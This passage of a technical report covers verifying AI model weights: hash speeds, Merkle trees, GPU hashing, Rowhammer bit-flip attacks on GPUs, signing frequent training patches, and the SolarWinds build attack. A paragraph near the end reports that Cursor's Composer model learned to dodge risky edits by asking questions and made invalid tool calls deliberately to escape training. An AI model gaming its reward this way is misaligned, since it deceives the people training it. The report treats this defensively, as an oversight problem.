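or about 17 minutes. If the operator divides the weights into 64 equal parts, called shards, and gives each one its own core, the hashing takes about 16 seconds. Storage then has to supply 128 gigabytes a second. Sixty-four machines that each read 2 gigabytes a second from their own drives can do this, but a single server may not. If its storage delivers 10 gigabytes a second, reading the weights takes 200 seconds, and five cores can hash them as fast as they arrive. The server has to read the weights anyway to load them, so hashing that keeps up with the storage adds little to the start-up time.

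### SHA-256 and BLAKE3

Two gigabytes a second is a realistic hashing speed for one core. eBACS, a project that benchmarks cryptographic software, lists the processor cycles each hash function needs per byte of a long input. Its pages *amd64 meteor,big* and *amd64 meteor,tiny* cover a large and a small core of the same machine. The clock rates used in this table to convert cycles into time are assumptions.

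| Core | Hash function | Cycles per byte | Gigabytes per second | Time for 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large, at 4 GHz | SHA-256 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 17 minutes |
| Large, at 4 GHz | BLAKE3 | 1.72 | 2.33 | 14 minutes |
| Small, at 2.5 GHz | SHA-256 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 21 minutes |
| Small, at 2.5 GHz | BLAKE3 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 22 minutes |

BLAKE3, a newer function designed for speed, is only about 19% faster than SHA-256 here on the large core and slightly slower on the small one. SHA-256 is this fast because many processors have special instructions for it. In CryptoHives' *Windows X64 AMD Ryzen 5 7600X Hash Benchmarks*, those instructions made SHA-256 about 4.5 times as fast as software without them. At that ratio, a core without the instructions would take 75 minutes to hash the 2 terabytes.

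BLAKE3 benefits more from extra cores and from wide vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. The BLAKE3 team's official implementation supports both. A server processor could run BLAKE3 much faster than the table shows, so an operator should time both functions on its own machines before choosing.

### Hashing in parallel with a Merkle tree

Adding cores doesn't speed up an ordinary SHA-256 hash of a single file. The function splits the file into 64-byte blocks m₁, m₂ and so on. It starts from a fixed value s₀ and computes

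sᵢ = h(sᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

for each block in turn, where h is a small mixing function. The last value is the file's hash. Since every step needs the result of the one before, a second core has nothing to work on. For 2 terabytes, one core has to perform about 31 billion steps in order.

A Merkle tree removes most of this waiting. Different cores hash different blocks at the same time, then combine the hashes in pairs until one remains. Here is a tree over four blocks, using the toy hash from the measured-boot example, which joins the digits of two values and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the blocks hash to 12, 35, 58 and 64.

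```
                    R = 63
                 /          \
         P12 = 71            P34 = 44
         /      \            /      \
    L1 = 12   L2 = 35   L3 = 58   L4 = 64
       |         |         |         |
    block 1   block 2   block 3   block 4
```

The developer signs R, the value at the top. A server that has only block 3 can check it with two more values, L4 and P12:

1. It hashes block 3 and gets 58.
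2. It joins 58 with L4. Dividing 5864 by 97 leaves 44.
3. It joins P12 with 44. Dividing 7144 by 97 leaves 63, which matches R.

If an attacker had altered block 3 so that its hash was 59, step 2 would give 47 and step 3 would give 66, so the server would reject the block. L4 and P12 can come from an untrusted source because, with a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find false values that lead from an altered block back to R. The server must decide for itself which position it is checking, or an attacker could send it block 2 and the matching values in place of block 3.

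The hash function, block size and tree shape all affect R, so the signed manifest has to specify them. The hashing scheme should also use one prefix for blocks of weights and another for pairs of hashes. Otherwise an attacker might pass off a pair of hashes as a block.

### Checking one shard on each machine

With 64 shards, a machine needs six extra hashes, or 192 bytes, to connect its own shard to R. It can verify its 31 gigabytes without downloading the other 63 shards. For so few shards, the developer could instead list all 64 hashes in the signed manifest, which would take only 2 kilobytes and be simpler to check.

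A tree with much smaller blocks is useful when the developer doesn't know how the operator will divide the model. Inference programs often spread each layer over several GPUs, so one GPU's share may consist of pieces from many files. With small blocks, the machine can verify just the blocks that contain those pieces. But small blocks need more storage for hashes. With 8,192-byte blocks, the bottom row of hashes for the 2 terabytes takes up 7.8 gigabytes. One-megabyte blocks reduce that to 64 megabytes, but a machine that needs a few kilobytes from a block has to read and hash the whole megabyte.

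The machines might also verify their shards against different releases. If 63 machines load release 42 and one loads release 41, all 64 checks can succeed, because the developer signed both. The machines should compare their values of R before any of them starts answering requests.

### Hashing in GPU memory

NVIDIA's GPUDirect technology can copy data straight from storage into GPU memory, which is faster than going through the server's main memory. But the CPU can't hash weights copied this way, because they never pass through it. The direct copy also bypasses dm-verity, which hashes data as the kernel reads it.

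*Sentry* describes software that hashes the weights after they reach the GPU. Each GPU thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes, and the threads then combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. Hashing is harder because PyTorch, a widely used library for running models, scatters a model's layers around GPU memory. One version of the software first copies the layers into a single region, which doubles the memory the model needs. Another hashes each layer separately, so that an auditor can see which layers someone changed. A third leaves the weights in place and finds them with a lookup table. This version was usually the fastest, and needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for an 8.6-gigabyte model. The software also offers lattice hashing, which can update a hash with little computation when few weights change.

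Hashing in place on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on a CPU. The speedup depended heavily on the hash function.

| Hash function | GPU | Speed compared with the CPU |
|---|---|---:|
| SHA-256, across all versions and models | RTX A6000 | 1.1 to 30 times |
| SHA-256, in place, largest model | A100 | 52 times |
| SHA-3, in place, largest model | RTX A6000 | 269 times |

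The 269-fold gain is for SHA-3, a newer standard than SHA-256. The gains for SHA-256 were smaller because the CPU had special instructions for it, which made the CPU much faster in those tests. A developer that signs SHA-256 hashes should expect the smaller gains.

Even those gains come from comparing a whole GPU with a 64-core CPU that hashed each model sequentially. Thirty of those cores, working on a Merkle tree in parallel, might have matched the A6000's best SHA-256 result. A server with idle cores therefore has less reason to hash on the GPU, unless the weights bypass the CPU or must be checked again later.

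The largest model in the tests had 1.6 billion weights, about 620 times fewer than the trillion in the example. A trillion-weight model would have to be spread over dozens of GPUs, while *Sentry* gives timings for single GPUs. Hashing is easy to split across GPUs, so similar speeds per GPU are plausible, but nobody has demonstrated them at that size. The tests also ran GPUDirect in a compatibility mode that still passes data through the CPU's memory, so they don't show how the software performs with direct transfers.

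For signing, the software copies the developer's private key into GPU memory, which gives up the protection of an HSM. A developer can keep most of the speed by computing the hash on the GPU and sending only the hash to the HSM.

### The Intel Labs design

The design that Spoczynski and Melara published in October 2025 takes a similar approach on Intel GPUs. If a model is too large for one GPU's memory, the software loads and hashes it a piece at a time. With several GPUs, each one hashes its own shard, and the software combines the results in a single tree. The claims for this design have very different kinds of support:

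| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| GPUs can compute SHA-256 and SHA-384 hashes from within PyTorch | Spoczynski and Melara implemented this |
| Speed rises almost in proportion to the number of GPUs | Reported as an observation, without timings |
| Verifying 100 gigabytes takes seconds instead of minutes | Stated as a result, without timings for a named model and GPU |
| Each gigabyte takes less than a millisecond | Stated without supporting data |
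| A terabyte-sized model could take seconds | Projected from a GPU memory speed of 3 terabytes a second |
| Hardware can attest the result and prevent tampering with the check | Projected, and dependent on Intel's TDX Connect |

The comparison with CPUs also uses a slow baseline. Spoczynski and Melara write that a CPU can need several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes with SHA-256, but a core that hashes 2 gigabytes a second needs only 50 seconds. They also estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each would take 50 to 100 hours. That implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 gigabytes a second, which fits the benchmark figures much better.

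Hashing a gigabyte in less than a millisecond would require a speed of more than 1,000 gigabytes a second. In *Sentry*, the A6000 ran SHA-256 at up to 30 times the CPU's speed, or roughly 60 gigabytes a second if the CPU managed two. That is less than a tenth of the 768 gigabytes a second that the A6000's memory can deliver, which suggests that calculation limited the speed, whereas the Intel projection assumes that memory would. Even if hashing reached 3 terabytes a second, the weights would still have to get to the GPU from the rest of the server. Spoczynski and Melara give the speed of a PCIe 5.0 connection, which carries that data, as 32 gigabytes a second, so transferring a terabyte would take 31 seconds.

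### Between the check and the use

A correct hash shows what the weights were when the server read them. If anyone can change them before the model runs, the server may use weights it never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap.

Spoczynski and Melara want to close the gap between verification and use by verifying and running the model on the same GPU, but their sample PyTorch code reads and hashes the weights file, then opens it again by name to load it. An attacker who swaps the file between the two reads can get unverified weights loaded, much as in the diffusers flaw. Unless the caller supplies signers' keys, the sample also marks the file as verified without comparing its hash with an expected value. Their procedure for very large models has a related problem. It clears each piece from GPU memory after hashing it, so the server has to load the piece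 again to use it.

The loader should instead read the file once into memory that other programs can't change, hash that copy and send the same copy to the GPU. This can take as much server memory as the model itself. To use less, the loader can check the block hashes against the signed R, then read the file in pieces and verify each one just before sending it to the GPU. Bao, a companion program to BLAKE3, verifies streamed data this way.

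Some loaders map a file into memory instead of copying it. The operating system may then drop parts of the file from memory to free up space and read them from disk again later. A single check at start-up wouldn't cover these later reads. dm-verity checks them too, but it has to hash the same data again.

Confidential computing guards against an attacker who alters the weights after these checks, in main memory or on the way to the GPU, but it needs suitable hardware and slows transfers. Hashing the weights after they arrive on the GPU would also reveal such a change. But a program on the CPU starts that hashing and reads the result, so an attacker who replaces the program can make any weights appear valid. The attestation report has to cover this program too.

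Checking on the GPU is also too late to stop malicious code in the file. PyTorch's older file format can contain instructions that run while the loader opens the file, before any weights reach the GPU. An operator that hashes on the GPU should use a format that contains only numbers and their descriptions, such as safetensors.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

The weights can also change after they reach the GPU. GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and the bits lie in closely packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same row thousands of times in a few hundredths of a second, which can make charge leak from nearby rows and flip bits there. The attacker never writes to the weights, so ordinary memory permissions don't prevent the attack.

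In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out the first such attack on a GPU with its own memory, separate from the CPU's. They searched four sections of an RTX A6000's memory for about 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip. They then attacked five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. The attacking program and the model took turns on the same GPU. The program released memory that contained a vulnerable bit, and the model's software then stored weights there.

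The damage depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit weight's exponent sets its size, and changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. One flip of this kind cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%. Flips in the bits that set a weight's finer digits had almost no effect. The file on disk did not change, so its signature remained valid.

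Later attacks targeted the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. Someone who corrupts a page table can gain access to other programs' data and rewrite weights deliberately, rather than flip a bit and hope it causes damage. One such attack, GPUBreach, can take over the whole system, including the models on the GPU, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. Schneier reported in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* in April 2026 that an attack of this kind works even with the server's IOMMU, which restricts the areas of main memory a device can reach, switched on.

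The number of flips has risen sharply. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare the results of five attacks on the A6000:

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte, without error correction |
|---|---:|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

The usual defence is error-correcting code (ECC), in which the GPU stores extra bits that it uses to find and repair errors. On these cards, one extra byte protects every 16 bytes of data. The GPU can repair one flipped bit in that group and detect two, but three can cause a wrong repair. The extra bytes take up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 gigabytes on a 48-gigabyte A6000. In 2025 tests by Lin and colleagues, ECC reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

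ECC was enough to stop the earlier attacks, but GPUThor gets past it. About once an hour with ECC on, the attack caused an error that the A6000 couldn't repair, which made the GPU unusable until it was reset. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after detecting such an error, and programs can use the corrupted data during that time. Lin and colleagues used these errors to gain full control of a server with ECC enabled. They also found triple bit flips that the GPU repaired wrongly without reporting an error, which in a model would leave a wrong weight in use.

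The known risk is mainly to GPUs with GDDR6 memory, which is common in workstations and some cloud services. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers found most of the 25 such GPUs they tested vulnerable. The largest models usually run on GPUs that use HBM memory instead. The GPUHammer tests caused no bit flips on an HBM-based A100, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports none on HBM in the later work. A test that flips no bits with one set of access patterns doesn't prove that the memory is safe, as the A6000's history shows. Still, a hospital or factory that runs a model on a workstation GPU has more immediate reason for concern than an operator using HBM.

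NVIDIA's notice of August 2026 recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring error counts and restricting untrusted programs. ECC is still worth using because it stops the weaker attacks and makes the stronger ones visible. A sudden rise in corrected errors may be the first sign of an attack, and reading the counter takes almost no effort. The researchers also advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other. This is the most effective precaution available now, but it is expensive if each customer uses only part of a GPU. It also doesn't protect a customer who runs someone else's malicious code on their own GPU. A fuller remedy needs stronger error correction or better refresh controls in new memory chips.

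### Checking again while the model runs

An operator can find changes that ECC misses by hashing the weights in GPU memory at intervals. At the estimated 60 gigabytes a second, checking 40 gigabytes takes about 0.7 seconds. Doing this every 30 seconds, the interval in an example from Spoczynski and Melara, would take about 2.2% of the GPU's time. Checking every ten minutes would take only 0.1%, but a damaged model could then give wrong answers for up to ten minutes. To avoid a noticeable pause, the software can hash a small part of the weights at a time, between requests.

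Many inference programs rearrange or convert weights to run faster, so the weights in GPU memory often differ from those in the signed file even when nothing has gone wrong. The operator then can't check them against the developer's hash. Instead, the loader should hash the converted weights immediately after a verified load and keep that hash in protected memory for later comparisons. This assumes the loader converted the weights correctly.

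If a later hash doesn't match, the server should stop answering requests and record which blocks changed. Reloading the verified file repairs the weights but doesn't remove an attacker, so the operator should move other customers' programs off the GPU and check its error counts before putting it back into service. An attacker who controls the server could disable the check, or restore the correct weights just before it runs. Repeated hashing is therefore good at catching accidental errors and crude tampering, but it can't replace isolation.

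## Signing weight updates that arrive many times a day

Cursor sells an AI programming tool and retrains its own model, Composer, on how people use the tool. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into scores, adjusts the weights and runs the new version through its test suites. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the version. A cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day.

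Weights move between machines even more often during a training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Usually one group of machines, the trainer, changes the weights while another group, the inference machines, makes the attempts. The inference machines need each new set of weights quickly, or they keep producing attempts from an outdated model.

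Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the trainer uploaded its changes to shared storage at every training step, and clusters in the US and Europe each rebuilt the model from there. *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, by Fireworks AI, which ran the inference machines, says that new weights took a few minutes to reach every cluster.

Systems that synchronise every few minutes send patches, which carry only the weights that changed, because sending the whole model each time would take far longer. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 87.5 minutes for copying a trillion-weight model between two of Amazon's cloud regions.

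### Which updates need a signature

Every release to users needs a signature and statements from the evaluators and release managers. Synchronising weights within a training run needs less because it doesn't deliver them to users. If the trainer sends weights directly to machines in the same guarded cluster over an authenticated connection, that connection may be enough protection.

An authenticated connection isn't enough when the weights pass through shared storage, because it authenticates only the storage service. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes an open-source system that works this way. The trainer uploads each patch to a storage bucket and sends the inference server a short message with the bucket and file names. Each patch includes a description of its contents, so there is no separate manifest, and an access token controls who can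 use the bucket. Anyone who stole a token with write permission could therefore supply weights to every inference server. The server should also refuse to load from any other bucket, because an attacker who could send it a message could otherwise direct it to their own.

An attack on these internal updates can still reach users. If someone alters the weights on the inference machines, those machines produce altered attempts, and the trainer learns from them. The effects may carry into the next release, which the developer signs without knowing of the attack. A developer should therefore sign every patch that crosses storage or networks outside the trainer's control. The machines that serve users should reject the key that signs these patches, so that someone who steals it can't send users weights that the evaluators haven't checked.

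The inference machines may also be untrusted. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a network called grail, which synchronises about every six minutes and in which anonymous volunteers run these machines. A volunteer might submit attempts from an old or altered model, so validator machines compare a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values with the one the right weights should produce, allowing for small differences between kinds of hardware.

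### Why so few weights change

Patches are small because of rounding. The trainer keeps each weight in 32 bits but sends the inference machines a 16-bit copy, usually in a format called BF16. BF16 has only 128 values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.01, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring values are about 0.000061 apart. Adam, the usual training algorithm, changes a weight at each step by roughly the learning rate, which is about 0.000003 in these experiments. A weight in the middle of its rounding interval would need about ten steps in the same direction before its 16-bit copy changed. The 32-bit copy accumulates these small changes, so training doesn't lose them.

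Miahi and Belilovsky measured this effect in five models of up to 7 billion weights, each over 400 training steps. On average, about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next, and more than 98% did even in the worst steps. Their patching system, PULSE, sends the positions and new values of the weights that changed. For a 7-billion-weight model on the grail network, the patches averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the whole model.

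Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found much the same in models of up to 671 billion weights and with several training methods. In a run with a 30-billion-weight model, they also compared number formats:

| Number format | Weights that changed per update |
|---|---:|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer steps than BF16) | 2.43% |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 0.614% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.066% |

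These figures hold only for small learning rates. Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates above about 0.000005 made their training unstable, so reinforcement learning tends to stay in the range where patches are small. Other kinds of training often use larger rates. Changes also build up between updates. In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, up to about 3% of the weights differed after 32 steps, so a release that follows hundreds of steps could need a much larger patch.

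The changed weights are spread throughout the model. Hu and colleagues found that about 95% of the model's tensors, the tables that store its weights, contained at least one change at each update. They also found that about 98% of expert tensors changed in every one of ten successive updates, even though the model uses these tensors for only some of its input. Skipping unchanged tensors would therefore save very little.

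### A checksum is not a signature

Each PULSE patch contains a SHA-256 hash of the whole model as it should be after patching. The receiver applies the patch, hashes all the weights and compares the result with the hash in the patch. If they differ, it discards the weights and starts again from the last full copy. In the grail runs, every transfer passed this check.

This is a good test for transmission errors and faulty patching software. On its own it wouldn't stop an attacker, who could put a matching hash in a false patch. In PULSE, the trainer also signs a manifest that lists the hash of each file, and this signature ties the patch and the checksum inside it to the trainer.

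NeMo-DCR's receivers check a hash of each piece of a patch before applying it and can check the written weights afterwards. These checks help the system recover from late, damaged and duplicate pieces, but without a signature they have the same weakness.

Patching cuts the transfer to a small fraction but leaves the final hash as slow as before. Miahi and Belilovsky timed both methods for the 7-billion-weight model on a connection of 400 megabits a second:

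| Step | Full copy | Patch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Download | 280 s | 2.2 s |
| Decompress and apply | – | 0.9 s |
| Hash the whole model | 0.8 s | 0.8 s |
| Total | 280.8 s | 3.9 s |

Hashing takes 0.3% of the time with a full copy and about a fifth with a patch. Hashing in 0.8 seconds implies 17.5 gigabytes a second, about nine times what one processor core can do with SHA-256, so a receiver using one core would need about 7 seconds. For a trillion-weight model, one core would need 17 minutes, which is longer than the six minutes between grail's updates.

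### Why a Merkle tree saves little

A Merkle tree seems to offer a shortcut, because a server that changes one block has to rehash only that block and the hashes above it. The saving depends on how many blocks an update leaves alone. Suppose that a fraction p of the weights change and that each weight changes independently of the others. A block of n weights then stays untouched with probability

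(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each weight changes independently with probability p = 0.00614, the rate Hu and colleagues measured, a block of 4,096 weights (8,192 bytes) has about a 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of staying unchanged. A 2-terabyte model has about 244 million such blocks, so the server will probably have to rehash all of them.

An update is more likely to leave a smaller block unchanged. With 32 weights per block, only about 18% of the blocks change. But each block is then 64 bytes and its hash is 32 bytes, so the bottom row of the tree takes up 1 terabyte and the whole tree about 2 terabytes, as much as the model itself.

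The server wouldn't save any work either. It would have to hash about 5.6 billion changed blocks and 16.3 billion pairs of hashes above them, since each changed block changes a hash at every level up to the top. Because SHA-256 adds padding, each of these 64-byte inputs takes two steps. That makes about 44 billion steps, compared with 31 billion for hashing the whole model from beginning to end. In a binary tree, no block size from 16 to 4,096 weights brings the total below 31 billion.

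That weights change independently is a strong assumption, because clustered changes would leave more blocks untouched. Miahi and Belilovsky write that changed weights "tend to cluster", which they infer from their patches getting smaller when they stored the gaps between positions. This is weak evidence, because random positions would also produce small gaps, about 100 weights on average when 1% of weights change.

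The longest gap between changed weights is a better test of whether the changes are independent. If they were, the longest run of unchanged weights in a tensor of 1 million to 100 million weights would be about 1,500 to 2,300. Hu and colleagues report maximum gaps in the low thousands for ordinary tensors, which agrees well with this estimate. Gaps of that size also mean that almost every block of 4,096 weights would contain a change, whether or not the changes were strictly independent.

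Hu and colleagues found that, by the tenth update, about three-quarters of the changed positions had already changed in an earlier update. If the changes had been independent, the share would have been about 6%. Even if a developer stored the frequently changing weights together, the remaining quarter of the changes would still be scattered over the rest of the model. If they were spread evenly, more than 99% of the 4,096-weight blocks in that part would still change.

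FP8 weights are different because so few of them change. With blocks of 256 weights, a tree a quarter of the model's size would cut the hashing by more than half. In some 8-bit formats, however, several weights share a scale factor, and Jiang and colleagues point out that changing it can alter many stored values at once. An operator should measure its own updates before building such a tree.

### Five ways to check an update

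These estimates are for a trillion BF16 weights, of which 0.614% change, and a core that hashes 2 gigabytes a second. The patch takes about 3.2 bytes per changed weight, which Hu and colleagues' compression can achieve, and the adapter is assumed to be 0.1% of the model's size.

| Method | Data to hash | Time on one core | What the server has to trust | Main way it fails |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
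| Rehash the whole model | 2 TB | 17 minutes | Nothing from earlier updates | Delays each update if cores are scarce |
| Sign the patch with the hash of its base | 20 GB | 10 seconds | Its record of the current version and the weights it already holds | An old error survives later updates |
| Merkle tree with 32-weight blocks | 1.4 TB | 23 minutes | That untouched blocks still match their stored hashes | Changes in untouched blocks go unnoticed |
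| Lattice hash with 4,096-weight blocks | 4 TB | More than 33 minutes | The stored total for the old weights | A short total allows forgery |
| New adapter on a fixed base | 2 GB | 1 second | The base it checked earlier | Someone alters the base after the check |

When releases arrive every five hours, the server should rehash everything. This takes about 16 seconds on 64 cores, and the server can do it on a copy in main memory while the GPUs keep answering requests with the old weights. The other methods matter when updates arrive every few minutes or the machine has few spare cores.

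### Signing a patch

A patch works correctly only on the exact weights from which the trainer computed it. If a server running release 40 applied the patch that turns release 41 into 42, it would end up with release 42's values in the positions the patch changes and release 40's everywhere else. The patch would be genuine, but nobody would have tested the resulting weights.

The signed manifest for a patch should therefore contain the hash of the base model (b), the hash of the patch (p), the hash of the finished model (t) and the release number (r). The server keeps its own protected record of the current model's hash (B) and the last release number (R). If the signature is valid, the server applies patch P only when

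H(P) = p, b = B and r > R.

The server then records t as its new B and r as its new R. It hasn't computed t from the weights, so B is only what the weights should hash to if every earlier step went well. By induction, the current model is right if the server checked the first model completely, nothing has altered the weights since, and the server applied each signed patch correctly. After a single mistake, this guarantee no longer holds for any later release.

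An interrupted update can cause such a mistake. NeMo-DCR sends most changes as masks that mark which bits of a weight to flip. Masks compress well, but applying one twice restores the old weight, and after a crash the receiver has no record of which masks it has already applied. When an attempt fails, NeMo-DCR sends the new values instead, which a receiver can safely write twice. Jiang and colleagues killed inference machines in the middle of updates, and after the retries every update passed its checks. A loader should also mark its record as unfinished before it writes the first weight, and should not serve the model until it has completed the update or reloaded a full copy.

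Later patches rarely repair an altered weight because each one rewrites so little of the model. If each patch's changes were independent of the others', about 73% of the altered weights would remain after 50 patches. The actual share would probably be higher, since patches tend to change the same positions repeatedly.

The remedy is to hash the whole model at intervals and compare the result with B. PULSE publishes a full copy of the model every 50 updates, and Hugging Face's system does so every ten. At one update every six minutes, 50 updates take five hours, which is a long time to run on altered weights. An hourly full check seems a reasonable default and would occupy one core for 17 minutes, or 28% of its time. If a check fails, the trainer should discard every attempt the machine has produced since its last successful check. Each attempt therefore needs a label with the machine and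 release that produced it.

But the machine can check a hash only if it has the weights in the layout that was hashed. Hugging Face's receiver keeps a copy of the model in main memory in the same layout as the published files, so it can compute the developer's hash. NeMo-DCR saves that memory by changing the weights in place on the GPU, after the inference program has rearranged them. Its operator could have a trusted machine rearrange the weights the same way and publish the expected hash of each GPU's share.

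### Adding hashes together

A lattice hash can be updated without a tree. The server hashes each block Wᵢ together with its position i, splits each result into parts of d bits, and adds the results part by part:

L = Σ h(i, Wᵢ) mod 2ᵈ.

When the blocks in a set C change, the server subtracts their old hashes and adds the new ones:

L′ = L + Σ [h(i, Wᵢ′) − h(i, Wᵢ)], summed over the blocks in C.

Suppose four blocks hash to 12, 35, 58 and 64. The server adds the hashes and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97, which is 72. If the third block's hash changes to 59, the server subtracts 58, adds 59 and gets 73 without looking at the other blocks. Each block's hash has to include its position, because addition ignores order and an attacker could otherwise swap two blocks without changing the total.

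The total must be much longer than an ordinary hash. An attacker who wants an altered model to match the signed total can try many versions of many blocks and look for a combination that adds up correctly. With 2ᵏ blocks to vary and a total of m bits, a method called the generalised birthday attack takes roughly

2^(k + m/(k + 1))

operations. SHA-512 and BLAKE2 give at most 64 bytes, or 512 bits. If an attacker varied about 4 million blocks (k = 22), a total of that length would fall after about 2⁴⁴ operations, which one computer with a good GPU could perform. LtHash, a lattice hash that engineers at Facebook published in 2019, uses 1,024 parts of 16 bits, or 2,048 bytes, and its designers estimate that breaking it would take at least 2²⁰⁰ operations. Anyone who uses the lattice hashing in *Sentry* should check the length of the total first, because 64 bytes falls far short of LtHash's parameters.

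When the total is long enough to be safe, the method saves no work on scattered changes. Nearly every block of 4,096 weights changes, so the server has to hash both the old and new versions of almost the entire model. If each weight were its own block, the server would make about 12 billion hashes of 2,048 bytes each, or 25 terabytes. Lattice hashing saves work when the changes are concentrated, such as when a developer retrains only a few layers. *Sentry* can also record a separate hash for each layer, which would suit the same case.

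### Changing only an adapter

An adapter avoids the problem by keeping the changes out of the base model. Nearly all of an adapter's weights change at every update, so Hu and colleagues' system sends the whole adapter, which the server can hash in about a second. The server checks the base model when loading it and again at intervals. Each adapter's signed record must still contain the hash of its base model.

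This is the simplest method to get right, but an adapter has far fewer weights than the model, so it may not be able to learn everything that full retraining would. Some operators also merge an adapter into the base to make the model run faster, which changes the base's weights so that they no longer match the signed hash. Keeping the two separate keeps verification fast and simple.

### A signing key that has to be online

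Two of three release managers can't meet to sign every update when updates arrive every five hours, let alone every six minutes. The signing key therefore has to be in a machine that signs automatically, preferably inside an HSM. Even with an HSM, an intruder on that machine could get malicious patches signed, so the developer has to limit what the online key can do.

The release managers can use their offline keys to sign a delegation to the online key. For a training run, the delegation might allow the key to sign patches only for one model, starting from one named base, for the inference machines in that run and for a limited range of release numbers. The Update Framework can restrict a delegated key to certain file paths, but the loader would have to enforce the other limits. Limiting the size of a patch would add little protection, because even one per cent of a trillion weights is 10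 billion, which leaves plenty of room for a backdoor.

The delegation should also expire soon. If the managers renew it every Monday for eight days, they sign about 52 times a year. Signing every release themselves, at one every five hours, would take 1,752 signatures a year. A thief could use the delegated key for at most eight days, or less if the developer notices the theft and revokes the key. Renewing the delegation daily would shorten that to a day or so, but people would have to sign at weekends. If nobody renews the delegation, the servers should keep their current weights and refuse new ones.

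For releases to users, the loader should require two signatures, one from the online training key and one from a second key held by a separate group of machines. These machines would download each candidate, compute its hash, run the tests and sign a statement only if the scores met thresholds that people had set and signed in advance. The FDA's change plans for medical devices similarly set acceptance criteria in advance. An intruder would then have to break into both the training system and the evaluation system, provided that the two don't share administrators or accounts.

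Each release's test scores should be compared with those of a fixed reference version as well as the previous release. If each release only had to score within 0.1 percentage points of the last, a model released every five hours could lose more than 14 points in a month without failing a test.

Good test scores don't reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the scoring didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor found the problem by monitoring the model and changed the scoring; otherwise, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. The paper also reports that the model had earlier made invalid tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor was discarding those examples from training.

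A developer can limit the damage by sending each release to a small share of the servers first and watching measures like these before sending it to the rest. The release managers can't approve each release at this pace, but they can review the week's releases, including any odd trends, before deciding whether to renew the delegation that lets the automatic process continue.

### Running out of signatures

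The pace also affects the choice of signature algorithm. An LMS key with a tree of height 15 can make only 32,768 signatures. At one every six minutes, a trainer makes 240 a day, so the key lasts

32,768 ÷ 240 ≈ 136 days.

The same key would last more than 18 years if it signed only one release every five hours. If the trainer split each update into 64 shards and signed every shard separately, the key would run out in just over two days. The trainer should instead sign one manifest that lists all the shards.

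Frequent signing also makes restoring backups more dangerous, because an HSM restored from a day-old copy would reuse up to 240 one-time keys.

ML-DSA avoids both problems, so it is a better choice for the online key, and its longer signatures add negligible size to a 20-gigabyte patch. LMS can still protect the delegation. If the release managers use an LMS key to authorise a new ML-DSA key every day, the LMS key's 32,768 signatures will last almost 90 years.

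## What a valid signature leaves unproved

A valid signature shows that someone with the right key approved those exact bytes, but the bytes may still be harmful. An attacker may have altered them before the key holder signed, the key holder may have made a mistake, or an insider may have sabotaged the work that produced them. Sound weights can also behave differently in deployment than in testing.

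### Tampering before the signature

Many US government agencies used Orion, SolarWinds' software for managing computer networks. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped investigate, describes how intruders put a backdoor into Orion. Their malware ran on a build server, a machine that turns source code into a finished program. When a build of Orion started, the malware replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. The intruders took care to avoid build errors, which would have made developers look closer.

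Reviewing the stored source code would not have revealed the backdoor. According to Krebs on Security (2021), SolarWinds signed the compromised software and sent it to customers as an ordinary update. The intruders had rehearsed by putting test code in an October 2019 update, about four months before they inserted the backdoor.

CoSAI cites SolarWinds as a case of a leaked signing key, but CrowdStrike's analysis describes a compromised build. An HSM or a rule requiring several signers would not have stopped the attack CrowdStrike describes, because the signers would all have believed they were approving their own product.

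SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* describes the company's remedy. SolarWinds destroys each build machine after a single task so that malware can't persist on it. It also made its builds deterministic, so the same source always produces the same bytes, and it runs them in parallel in separate environments. If an intruder tampered with one build, its output would differ from the other's. To avoid that mismatch, the intruder would have to compromise both environments or put the malicious code in the shared source, where reviewers could read it.

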